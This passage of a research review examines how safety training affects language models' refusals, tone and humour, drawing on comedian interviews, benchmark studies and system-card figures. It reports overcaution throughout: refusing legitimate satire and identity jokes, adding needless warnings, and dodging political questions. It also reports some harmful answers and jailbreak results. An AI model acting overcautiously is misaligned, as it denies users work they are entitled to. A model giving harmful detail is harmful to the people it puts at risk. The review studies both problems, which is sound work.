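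The comedians argued that this moderation erases minority perspectives, because the majority becomes the default subject when a model refuses to write about some groups but not others. Moderation removed some material by and about minorities but did not remove clichés. The chatbots' writing about other cultures was also often shallow. For example, the characters in a scene set in Sweden didn't have typically Swedish names, and a conversation in Indian languages kept the names Maria, Evan and Lexi.

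These interviews describe chatbots from 2023 and can't be used to identify which stage of training was responsible. The comedians blamed a mixture of moderation, training data and attempts to please a broad audience. Preference training could explain the blandness even without any refusals, and pretraining data could explain the names. The researchers had expected complaints about censorship, stereotypes and blandness, and their discussion questions raised these subjects directly.

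A newer survey suggests that refusals are a less common problem for comedians than the workshops might imply. Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization*, surveyed 45 stand-up comedians, who mostly used language models to polish or review scripts. Among those who used AI, 31.4% had encountered safety refusals and only 5.7% encountered them often, which matches 11 and 2 people out of 35. The survey didn't establish whether the refused material was harmful.

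### Offensive speech and harmful speech

Mirowski and colleagues distinguish offensive language from harmful speech. Offensive language uses words that many people consider insulting, but among people who don't take them that way. For example, members of a group may use a slur about themselves to take away its power. Harmful speech uses similar words to abuse or silence people. Comedians make a related distinction between "punching up" at people with power and "punching down" at people without it.

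A list of forbidden words can't separate jokes about identity from harassment, because the difference depends on who is speaking, to whom and why. A live audience knows most of this, but a model usually has only the text of the request. A request for jokes about Asian women could come from an Asian comedian or from someone planning to harass a colleague.

Mirowski and colleagues suggest giving models more of this context and letting communities set their own standards for a model, instead of training one model to suit everybody. But they note that a comedian can belong to the group in the joke and answer to an audience, and a model can do neither. People might therefore reject a slur from a model that they would accept from a performer. This objection is weaker if the model is only a writing tool. One participant said that the artist who performed the material was responsible for it.

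### Swapping the speaker and the target

More recent models do distinguish between punching up and punching down. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, wrote 80 requests for a joke by one kind of person about another, then swapped the two. If R(A→B) is the refusal rate for jokes by A about B, the gap between the two directions is

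|R(A→B) − R(B→A)|

They tested 33 identities and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as a refusal or not. The table shows the gap in refusal rates, in percentage points, for some of the pairs. In every row, the models refused more often when the second person joked about the first than the other way round.

| Pair | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
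| Poor, wealthy | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Disabled, able-bodied | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Black, white | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Gay, straight | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Female, male | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |

These pairs had the largest gaps in their categories, so typical gaps are smaller. Some requests were also openly hostile, such as one for a joke that attacks someone for being stupid, so many of the refusals may be justified.

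Kim and colleagues call the gaps unfair because changing only the identities changed the model's answer. But a comedian who believes in punching up would want models to treat the two directions differently. A model with no gap would pass this fairness test without making that distinction. The refusal rates for jokes that punched up support the comedians' complaint better than the gaps do. On average, models other than Grok refused 71% of requests for an American's joke about a Chinese person and 41% when the roles were reversed.

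The models also seemed to apply a fixed ranking of groups. In a second test, Kim and colleagues used 400 jokes that didn't mention identity and varied only who told each joke to whom. The models judged each speaker's intention, which the researchers scored as 1 for malicious, 0 for uncertain and −1 for benign. Claude's average score was 0.77 higher when an able-bodied person told the jokes to a disabled person than when the roles were reversed. A human listener might also be more suspicious of the able-bodied speaker, but the jokes weren't about disability.

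Grok's gaps were mostly much smaller. Kim and colleagues included it as a model trained with less censorship, so this result fits the idea that safety training causes the gaps. But Grok also differs from the other models in many ways, and its gap for Black and white people was larger than Claude's.

Uneven refusals can also leave some groups less protected. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three models for demeaning material about 41 groups, most of it not jokes. The models refused most often when the request targeted transgender, Jewish, Muslim or Mexican people, and less often when it targeted men, Americans or French people. In one example, a model refused to write stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French.

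### Stereotypes and humour scores

Refusing fewer jokes would not necessarily produce better comedy. Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, found that automatic judges tend to score demeaning jokes as funnier. They had six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, write punchlines for 10,000 joke openings from Reddit. The openings came from jokes that a classifier had labelled stereotypical, but they contained no stereotype themselves, so the models had an easy opportunity to add one.

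The researchers measured humour in two ways. They trained one model on Reddit jokes to predict log(upvotes + 1), and its predictions correlated with the real scores at about 0.5. They also had a language model label each joke "not funny", "amusing" or "hilarious". Other classifiers and a language model rated the jokes for stereotypes and toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful content.

Dogra and colleagues report that stereotypical or toxic jokes gained 10% to 21% in average humour score. That range seems to reflect the larger effects in individual models. Averaged over the six models, the rise given in the preprint's results section is up to 7% for stereotypes and about 6% for toxicity. The score is a logarithm, so a small rise can represent many more votes. With natural logarithms, an increase from 3.0 to 3.3 means going from about 19 upvotes to 26.

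The language model labelled 81% of the strongly stereotypical jokes hilarious, compared with 69% of the jokes without stereotypes. But the correlations between its labels were weak, at 0.10 between humour and stereotypes and 0.21 between humour and toxicity. Its labels are also a poor guide to what people find funny, because it rated over two thirds of these jokes hilarious.

To check the link against human taste, the researchers used satirical headlines from *Getting Serious about Humor*, which people had already rated. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and a Mistral model had written the headlines by rewriting serious ones. For all three models, the headlines that people found funny contained stereotypes more often:

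| Model | Stereotypes in unfunny headlines (%) | Stereotypes in funny headlines (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 16 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 21 |
| Mistral | 15 | 24 |

The human check supports the link only weakly, because the samples were small. The published percentages match 21 of 158 unfunny headlines and 25 of 117 funny ones, a difference of 8 percentage points, which is a little less than twice its standard error. The toxicity results are even less useful, because the judge had labelled more than 80% of the original serious headlines toxic, possibly because the news was grim.

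Even a weak link is a reason for caution. A developer who used one of these humour scores as a reward would slightly favour demeaning jokes, and preference training can turn a slight preference into a consistent one. Picking the highest-scoring joke from several candidates would have a similar effect.

Asking for inoffensive jokes helped only partly. When the researchers told two of the models to complete the jokes "without being offensive", the share of jokes with stereotypes fell from 61% to 52% in one and from 61% to 44% in the other. Toxicity fell by only one or two percentage points. The models had already been trained as assistants, and they still wrote stereotypes. The study didn't test their base versions, so we can't tell whether that training had made stereotypes less common.

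Stereotypes may also be an easy way for a model to finish a joke. In the three OLMo models, strongly stereotypical punchlines were slightly more predictable than punchlines without stereotypes, although the other three models showed the opposite. Predictable stereotypes could help explain how a joke can be both bland and biased, as the comedians complained.

### Turning plain text into jokes

Cui, Yue and colleagues tested how a model rewrites plain text as a joke, a task closer to how their comedians used AI. They took texts that people had labelled as humorous, including some with harmful content, and made a plain version of each. They then showed the model one plain text with its humorous version as an example, and asked it to make another plain text funny. In a second version, the model had to rewrite the example text itself, so it could restore the original joke.

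The baseline task was to continue existing humorous text. GPT-5.1 rated the results for toxicity and stereotypes, and human experts reviewed the ratings. The table combines mild and severe toxicity. It also shows how often the models refused openly harmful requests, such as one for a plan to smuggle a bomb. Those refusal rates come from a separate test that didn't include Qwen.

| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Toxic when continuing humour (%) | Toxic when rewriting a new text (%) | Toxic when rewriting the example (%) |
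|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 93 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98 | 3.2 | 10.2 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | – | 3.8 | 11.0 | 14.0 |

GPT-OSS refused nearly all the openly harmful requests, but about a tenth of its rewritten jokes were toxic. DeepSeek refused the fewest requests and wrote the most toxic jokes. A model's refusals may therefore be related to the content of its jokes, but four models are too few to tell.

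The paper doesn't give refusal rates for the rewriting task itself. The judge rated at least 90% of each model's rewritten texts as amusing or better, which suggests that refusals were rare. But it also rated 63% of the deliberately plain texts as amusing, so its ratings are weak evidence that the models wrote jokes at all.

The increase in toxicity doesn't come entirely from the models. The example they were given could contain harmful humour, and continuing a joke is a different task from rewriting plain text. The new texts came from a collection of Chinese jokes, while the texts in the easier version were English headlines. Stereotypes rose only when the model rewrote the text in the example, from an average share of 4.9% to 8.5%. For new texts, the share was 5.0%, almost the same as the baseline, although Cui, Yue and colleagues say that both toxicity and stereotypes rose.

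### Playing villains

Fiction offers another test of whether models can write unpleasant material convincingly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt called the model an expert actor and described the character and the scene. Other language models then looked for words or actions that didn't fit the character, and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

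S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the total severity, Dₘ is the highest single severity and T is the number of times the character speaks. For example, one lapse with a severity of 4 in a scene with six speeches gives 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5.

| Character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The gap between paragons and villains is 0.59, roughly the amount deducted for one extra severity point per character. Most of it appears between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish without necessarily meaning harm. Yi and colleagues infer that safety training suppresses the behaviour needed to play a villain. But if training to refuse harmful requests were the main cause, we might expect a larger drop between egoists and villains, because villains set out to hurt people. Training models to be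 honest and considerate in general could explain the pattern better.

In one scene between two scheming fantasy rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 replaced their subtle manipulation with insults, shouting and physical threats, which shows that the models weren't simply avoiding unpleasant content. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model that scored highest on villains, kept the rulers trying to outwit each other.

Yi and colleagues cite the Claude models' low villain scores as evidence for their explanation, since these models are known for strong safety training. But Grok 4 scored 2.54 on villains, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.56, although Grok's refusals in Kim and colleagues' study suggest it is less restrictive. The penalties for individual traits are also mixed. Villains described as deceitful lost 3.54 points on average and cruel ones lost 3.33, but loyal ones lost 3.74. Loyalty doesn't conflict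 with safety training, so some villains may be hard to play for other reasons, such as a complicated mixture of traits.

The study used language models as judges, and because it compared finished models, it can't separate the effects of refusal training from those of other training. It does show that models can answer a request for fiction and still make the characters less convincing, which a count of refusals would miss.

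### How to find the cause

A model can refuse legitimate satire and still write demeaning jokes because the two problems can arise at different points. The model may refuse a request that names a minority group before it has written anything. An innocent joke opening contains nothing to trigger a refusal, but the model may then add a stereotype in the punchline. Making a model refuse more requests that mention identity would block more of the comedians' legitimate satire without necessarily making the jokes in Dogra and colleagues' test less demeaning.

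Researchers could test whether refusal training contributes to either problem by training three copies of the same base model on the same ordinary conversations. The first copy's training data would contain no refusals. The second would also learn to refuse requests for hateful jokes. The third would learn the same refusals, together with good answers to legitimate requests for satire and jokes about identity. The first two copies would get extra ordinary conversations so that all three receive the same amount of training.

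All three copies would then attempt requests written by comedians from different groups, complete neutral joke openings and play the same fictional villains. People from the groups in the jokes would judge whether the results were demeaning, and the intended audiences would judge whether they were funny. None of the judges would know which copy wrote each result.

If the second copy refused more legitimate satire than the first, training on refusals would be the cause. If the third copy refused less of it than the second, that would suggest that better examples could fix the problem. Comparing the jokes from neutral openings would show whether learning to refuse hateful requests makes stereotypes more or less common. Repeating the experiment with preference training added to every copy would help show how much of the blandness comes from judges' tastes rather than refusals.

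## How large are the trade-offs between harmlessness, helpfulness and style?

Recent assistants refuse few harmless requests in their developers' own tests, often well under 1%. Some safer models refuse more of them, but others have become safer while refusing fewer. Tone isn't closely related to either safety or how often a model refuses harmless requests, and developers publish fewer figures about it.

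### Two rates

Two rates describe the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness: the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Lower is better for both, but a model can bring the first to zero by refusing every request, or the second to zero by answering every request, so neither rate means much alone.

Suppose that a model gives every request a danger score and refuses when the score is above a threshold t. Harmless requests have scores that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harmful requests have the same spread around a higher mean, δ. Then

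harmless requests refused = 1 − Φ(t)

harmful requests answered = Φ(t − δ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table shows both rates, in per cent, for a model that separates the two groups fairly well (δ = 3) and one that separates them better (δ = 4).

| Separation (δ) | Threshold (t) | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
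| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 15.9 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Moving the threshold improves one rate and worsens the other. A model can improve both only if it gets better at telling the two groups apart. For example, both rates are lower in the fourth row of the table than in the second. Economists, and now AI developers, call a change that makes something better and nothing worse a Pareto improvement.

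Adding harmless examples in the *STAR-1* experiment looks more like a change in the threshold for refusal, because false refusals fell but the models also became less safe. Removing the refusal statement from Kim and Kim's training data comes closer to better separating harmful requests from harmless ones, because compliance rose far more for the harmless requests.

Unlike this simple model, real models can answer part of a request or leave out the dangerous details. The two rates then depend on how the grader treats such answers.

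### When harmful requests are rare

Most people who use an assistant probably aren't asking for anything harmful, so even a low false refusal rate can affect many of them. If p is the share of requests that are harmful and f is the false refusal rate, then the number of harmless requests refused for each harmful request received is

f(1 − p) / p

If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and the model refuses 1% of harmless requests, it refuses about 10 harmless requests for each harmful one it receives. Even if it refuses 95% of the harmful requests, about 91% of its refusals are mistakes.

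The same formula shows why a developer might use different thresholds for different users. If a model refused 5% of everyone's harmless requests, it would refuse about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. But in a group where 1 request in 10 is harmful, it would refuse fewer than one harmless request for every two harmful ones. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its current flagship model, describes training the model so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This helps only if the flags are accurate, because harmless users who are flagged will get more refusals.

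The two kinds of mistake aren't equally bad, so these counts aren't enough to set the threshold. Refusing a question about weedkiller is a nuisance, while giving useful instructions for a weapon could lead to deaths. The false refusal rate from a test also doesn't apply to all requests, because tests use harmless questions on sensitive subjects and most everyday requests are nothing like them.

### Two goals in the preference data

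In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early paper on RLHF, Bai and colleagues (2022) write that helpfulness and harmlessness "often stand in opposition to each other". They collected separate sets of comparisons for the two qualities and mostly let crowd workers decide what the words meant. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke harmful answers.

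This conflict affected the finished models less than the data might suggest. Models trained only on helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. Models trained on both kinds of data were much less harmful and, according to Bai and colleagues, still very helpful. *Constitutional AI* later compared its own method with the same two types of model.

A model can satisfy both the harmlessness judges and the helpfulness judges if it can distinguish the two kinds of request. The conflict matters most for requests that could be either kind. Suppose judges prefer a refusal to an answer 90% of the time in the harmlessness data and 10% in the helpfulness data. If the reward model can't distinguish which dataset a request comes from, it learns an average of the two preferences. With equal amounts of data, the average is 50%, so the refusal and the answer get the same reward.

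If 70% of the data is about harmlessness, the average becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%, and the refusal's reward is higher by log(0.66/0.34) ≈ 0.66. With β = 0.1, the best solution multiplies the odds of a refusal by more than 700. A refusal that the reference model gave once in 1,000 answers would appear in over 40% of answers. In this example, the mix of data has a very large effect, but only on requests that the reward model can't tell apart.

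*Safe RLHF* (2023) tried to make the conflict explicit by having annotators rank each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also marked each answer as harmful or harmless. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The more harmless answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the more helpful one gives a complete and well-organised reply. Separate rankings let the developer set the balance between the two qualities during training, instead of leaving each annotator to decide privately how much each one counts.

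Harmlessness data can also improve judgements of helpfulness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or a mixture of both. The helpfulness models did best on standard helpfulness tests, but the harmlessness models did better on adversarial tests. These include answers that look helpful but are misleading or don't follow the instructions precisely.

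The paper concludes that harmlessness training makes reward models harder to deceive. Another possible explanation is that helpfulness data teaches a reward model to give higher scores to long, eager answers, and harmlessness data doesn't. Either way, the results are about models that score answers, and an assistant trained with those scores might not show the same pattern.

### How much safety data is enough

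The benefit of adding safety examples to fine-tuning data seems to level off early. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples from 0% to 60% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Jailbreaks became much less successful as soon as the data included some safety examples, but increasing the share beyond 5% made little further difference. Pham and colleagues also saw safety level off, while false refusals kept rising.

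A small share of safety data also seems to be enough to preserve refusals during later training. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of direct harmful requests in one set rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2%. A developer who leaves out safety data to avoid false refusals may therefore lose much of the model's safety.

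The same study shows that fine-tuning data can greatly change a model's balance between harmlessness and helpfulness. It mainly examines a method of adding short reflections on values to pretraining texts. Minder and colleagues compared several versions of this method with SafeLM, an existing model whose pretraining data included refusals and moral lessons. SafeLM was harder to jailbreak than their own small models, but it refused 33.2% of harmless test prompts, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for theirs.

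They then fine-tuned SafeLM's base model on their own data. False refusals fell to 17.3%, and jailbreaks succeeded more often. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the difference came from the training after pretraining. The comparison doesn't show which part of the fine-tuning data was responsible, because the two datasets differed in more than their refusals.

### What recent system cards report

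Developers publish the results of safety tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives both rates for five models in the same test. The requests are in seven languages and cover 16 areas of the company's usage policy, and the harmless ones are on sensitive subjects. Anthropic tested the models without a system prompt through its API, which other companies use to build products. It also tested the models available in its chat service with that service's system prompt.

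The table gives both rates in per cent. Anthropic reports the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response, so the figures for harmful answers are 100 minus that share.

| Model | Harmful answers, API | False refusals, API | Harmful answers, chat service | False refusals, chat service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66 | 0.09 | 1.46 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 1.54 |
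| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 1.49 | 0.49 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54 | 0.35 | 1.21 | 0.55 |

On the API, a safer model didn't always refuse more harmless requests. Fable 5 gave harmful answers less often than Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and it also refused harmless requests less often. But Opus 5 showed the usual trade-off when compared with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It refused fewer harmless requests and gave more harmful answers.

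The trade-off is much clearer in the chat service. Sonnet 5 gave the fewest harmful answers and the most false refusals, and Opus 4.8 ranked second on both measures. Opus 5 and Fable 5 had almost identical results.

Every model also gave fewer harmful answers and more false refusals in the chat service than on the API. Anthropic attributes the drop in harmful answers to the safety instructions in the system prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the API figures for Opus 5 combine results with and without reasoning before the answer, while the chat service always uses reasoning. Still, much of the difference probably comes from instructions rather than training.

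Suppose, for illustration, that a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 20,000 harmless ones on sensitive subjects, and that the model never refuses the rest. At Opus 5's API rates, it would give about 37 harmful answers and refuse 18 harmless requests. At its rates in the chat service, it would give about 15 harmful answers and refuse 94 harmless requests. The chat version would therefore give 22 fewer harmful answers but refuse 76 more harmless requests, so it is better if one harmful answer is at least three and a half times as bad as one false refusal.

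That judgement depends on what the harmful answers contain. Anthropic traces Opus 5's slightly worse result on the API mainly to conversations about illegal drugs and disordered eating, where the model sometimes gave more practical detail than it should have. For example, it gave a personal numerical target to someone with signs of an eating disorder. Many of these failures were therefore a matter of degree, and a rate that counts them all equally doesn't show how serious each one was.

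Newer Claude models also seldom refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely did so, but that it gave harmless responses to harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), which summarises the system cards, gives figures for requests about disordered eating. On the API, Opus 5.5 gave a harmless response to 95.64% of the harmful requests, compared with 96.89% for Opus 5, and refused none of the harmless ones.

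A small test can't rule out a low refusal rate. A model that refuses none of 300 harmless requests could still plausibly have a true refusal rate as high as 1%. In another test on the same website, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections and refused one of 300 legitimate ones (0.33%). Its predecessor refused none, and Anthropic notes that the difference is within the margin of error.

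### Which figures are comparable

These figures are comparable within one test but seldom between system cards. Anthropic changes its tests from time to time, and warns that even the same model's results vary between cards for this reason. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76%. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on a later card, reports 99.78% for Opus 4.5 and describes the test as saturated, meaning that models had almost no room left to improve on it. Opus 5's much lower rate of 96.34% on the API may therefore reflect a change in the test rather than a decline in harmlessness.

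False refusal rates have the same limitation. The commentary gives 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. It is reasonable to compare these three with one another, because they appear side by side in the card, but not with Opus 5's 0.09%.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled more harmful requests safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 did, and gave more help with legitimate ones. OpenAI tested the models on difficult conversations based on real use, many of them chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. It warns that the error rates don't represent average use, and that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable. Anthropic's main test includes many clear cases, so a higher error rate for Astra wouldn't mean that it was worse than Claude.

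OpenAI's comparison is good evidence that Astra did better than its predecessors on these conversations. But choosing conversations that older models handled badly favours any new model, because it will probably make at least some different mistakes.

Both companies ran these tests without the separate filters they use in their products, so the results describe the models themselves. Users may get more refusals than the models gave in these tests. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says it temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity while it works to reduce its filters' false alarms. Its filters for Opus 5 had been less strict than those for Fable 5. They allow people to look for weaknesses in source code, which the Fable 5 filters blocked, and they block much less defensive programming.

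### Refusals by coding agents

False refusals are more common when a model works as a coding agent, which writes and runs programs by itself. Security work is especially difficult because attackers and defenders may use the same techniques. Anthropic tested its models ten times on each of 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 permitted ones, such as checking a website for weaknesses.

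Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the malicious requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, up from 88.7%. Changing only the threshold for refusal couldn't have improved both rates, so the newer model must have become better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

Other Claude models do show the trade-off. Opus 5.5 helped with permitted security tasks more often than any other model compared in its system card, but it also had the lowest refusal rate for malicious tasks, at 81.0%. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 reports that it refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

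Small differences in this test don't mean much. Repeating each request ten times measures a model's consistency, but the test still contains only 61 different malicious requests. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which refused 88.5%, amounts to fewer than five of them. Haiku's improvement amounts to about 11 malicious requests and 6 permitted ones, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

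### Effects on knowledge and reasoning

Safety training could also weaken a model's knowledge or reasoning. Most of the experiments described so far found a small loss or none.

Minder and colleagues mostly found the same when they added reflections on values to pretraining. Models trained on these reflections throughout pretraining generally kept their abilities. When the reflections were added only towards the end, the larger model, with 3 billion parameters, lost a little ability, but the smaller one did not. Minder and colleagues suggest that the loss could be due to chance, or that the model had used some of its capacity for values instead of facts.

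They also removed the refusal direction from finished models, which made the models easy to jailbreak but left their general abilities unchanged. Refusal training therefore doesn't seem to hold back knowledge the model would otherwise use. This test can't detect knowledge the model lost during safety training, because removing the direction wouldn't bring it back.

The trade-off can be larger when training is less careful, as happened with Son and colleagues' models when they learned safety refusals first.

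Some apparent losses of ability are really refusals. If a model would answer 80% of exam questions correctly but refuses 1% of them at random, its score falls by 0.8 percentage points even though its ability hasn't changed. On an exam about viruses or computer security, where refusals are more common, the loss could be much larger. Researchers can distinguish the two by reporting refusals separately from wrong answers.

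None of this evidence shows how much ability commercial models lose through safety training. To measure this, a developer would have to release two versions of the same model, one with safety training and one without, and test both. The newest models are more capable than older ones and less prone to false refusals, but that only shows that other improvements can outweigh any loss from safety training.

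### Tone as a separate measurement

A model can have a low false refusal rate and still give answers that people dislike. Suppose a model refuses 0.5% of harmless requests and adds a needless warning to 5% of its other answers. A developer that measured only refusals would miss the warnings, which are about ten times as common.

Developers have begun to measure tone, though they rarely publish exact figures. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive or needlessly judgmental caveats. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 improved on honesty and flattery, except for "wet blanket" responses (in ordinary English, a wet blanket is someone who spoils other people's enjoyment).

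Opus 5's tone and refusals changed in different directions. Anthropic had one model question it in about 3,200 simulated sessions and another score its behaviour on several dozen traits, and the scores showed a slightly more condescending tone. Employees who tried the model before release had also complained about condescension, especially in early versions, as well as dramatic phrasing and unprompted apologies. Yet on the API, Opus 5 refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.8 and gave more harmful answers. If a stern tone came mainly from a tendency to refuse, Opus 5 should have been less condescending than Opus 4.8.

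That comparison can't rule out an effect of refusal training on tone, because Anthropic changed many other things between the two models. The complaints were also informal, and the simulated sessions included many attempts at misuse, which may call for a stern reply. But the comparison shows that a developer can reduce false refusals without improving the model's tone.

A better style of refusal can also make a model less safe. Anthropic's reviewers found that Opus 5 often explained what was wrong with a request where Opus 4.8 would have just refused. In conversations about violent extremism, for example, Opus 5 more often responded to conspiracy theories by citing law or research. But some of its explanations revealed too much. When it refused to help with a campaign of fake social media posts, its explanation could help the user anticipate how platforms detect such campaigns.

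Kim and Kim found that specific explanations cause fewer false refusals than stock sentences, but their tests counted whether a model complied with harmful requests, which might miss refusals that contain useful hints. Naming the harmful act in an explanation is fairly safe, but describing how people get caught is less safe.

Harmlessness and helpfulness also conflict in creative requests. Opus 5's failures in several subjects were concentrated in requests presented as fiction, role-play or a mock-up, where it wrote things it might otherwise have refused. Training it to be stricter with such requests could prevent some of these failures, but could also make it less useful to novelists and comedians.

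Anthropic's reviewers found that Opus 5.5's answers in conversations about disordered eating were shorter and warmer than Opus 5's. Opus 5.5 was also less likely to make unfounded claims about the user's feelings or to suggest numbers that could become targets. In the single-request test, however, its harmless response rate on the API was slightly lower than Opus 5's. These were different tests, and neither shows that the warmer tone caused the lower rate.

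Excessive caution can also make a model evasive. Anthropic used simulated sessions to measure eight kinds of misleading behaviour in Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of which was dodging questions on sensitive political or social topics or answering them too cautiously. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the other seven, but about the same on this one, and slightly worse than most other recent Claude models. In a separate test with 1,350 pairs of political requests, it refused less often than Sonnet 5, which suggests that a model can refuse less without becoming more direct.

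Some of these habits depend heavily on instructions. In the political test, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of its answers on the API and in 60.2% in the chat service, whose system prompt asks for balance. The model had the same training in both settings, but a user who compared them would notice a large difference in manner. Some readers would call the extra material fair and others hedging.

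## Which changes in training limit the spread?

Several changes to training make models refuse fewer harmless requests with little or no loss of safety. Developers can add better examples, have the model reflect before it refuses, or reward safe answers instead of refusals. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small models, and researchers have seldom checked whether these changes affect a model's tone on ordinary requests.

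### Harmless requests that look harmful

Harmless training examples help most when they resemble the harmful ones. Writing such examples by hand is slow, so *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write 16,000 of them in 44 categories. One model listed the people, places, objects and ideas in existing harmful prompts. Another used the lists to write a prompt that sounded dangerous but wasn't, and a third judged whether it was harmless. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test group refused it and a final check confirmed it was harmless. If a prompt failed, the writing model tried again with feedback.

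The same group of models refused an average of 40% of the prompts in the resulting collection, 12% of those in XSTest and 6% of those in OR-Bench. Human annotators then helped select 1,100 prompts for a test, and the other 15,000 became training data.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on this data substantially reduced needless refusals without harming safety or general ability. But the training answers could make a model's tone more cautious. Each one distinguishes safe from unsafe readings of the request, answers the safe one in detail, explains any concerns, and encourages the user to clarify their intent or consult a professional. It ends with a summary and a reminder to be careful. That format may suit a truly ambiguous question, but it would be tiresome in every answer about killing weeds.

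The test's grading could hide this problem. One of its two measures counts a partial answer as a success if it avoids harmful content and still engages with the request. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.7% on that measure, but 87.5% when the judge classified each answer as either compliance or refusal.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* makes harmless examples easier to obtain by building them from the harmful requests in a developer's own training set. The examples therefore match the mistakes that training set is likely to cause.

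### Separating the two groups before teaching refusals

Lu and colleagues changed how a model represents requests before it learned to refuse any of them. Their method, contrastive refinement, starts from an account of how training on one request affects another:

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here x is a harmful request that the model is learning to refuse, x′ is another request, and K measures how similarly the two requests affect the model's parameters during training. If K is high, learning to refuse x also makes the model more likely to refuse x′. In one of the models tested, K was high between harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded harmful, and ordinary refusal training hardly changed K.

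The researchers therefore added a training stage to reduce K. They gave the model 250 safe XSTest questions and 500 harmful requests, and adjusted its activations at a middle layer to be more alike for requests from the same group and less alike for requests from different groups. The adjustment was stronger for pairs that were hard for the model to separate. They then fine-tuned the model on refusals and ordinary answers.

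The earlier simplified model of refusals shows why this could work. The activations of a burglary request, (4, 3), and a balloon question, (2, −1), had a positive dot product, so learning to refuse the burglary request raised the balloon question's refusal score. If refinement moved the balloon question's activations to (1, −2), the dot product would be −2, and the same training would slightly lower its score.

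The table compares contrastive refinement with ordinary refusal training and with a simpler remedy, which added answers to the same XSTest questions to the fine-tuning data. The first number in each cell is the average percentage of harmless requests the model complied with across four tests, excluding XSTest because the models had trained on it. The second is the percentage of harmful requests that got a safe response.

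| Model | Refusal training only | XSTest answers added | Contrastive refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78 / 72 | 78 / 77 | 88 / 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 / 95 | 78 / 95 | 88 / 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 82 / 93 | 82 / 91 | 92 / 91 |

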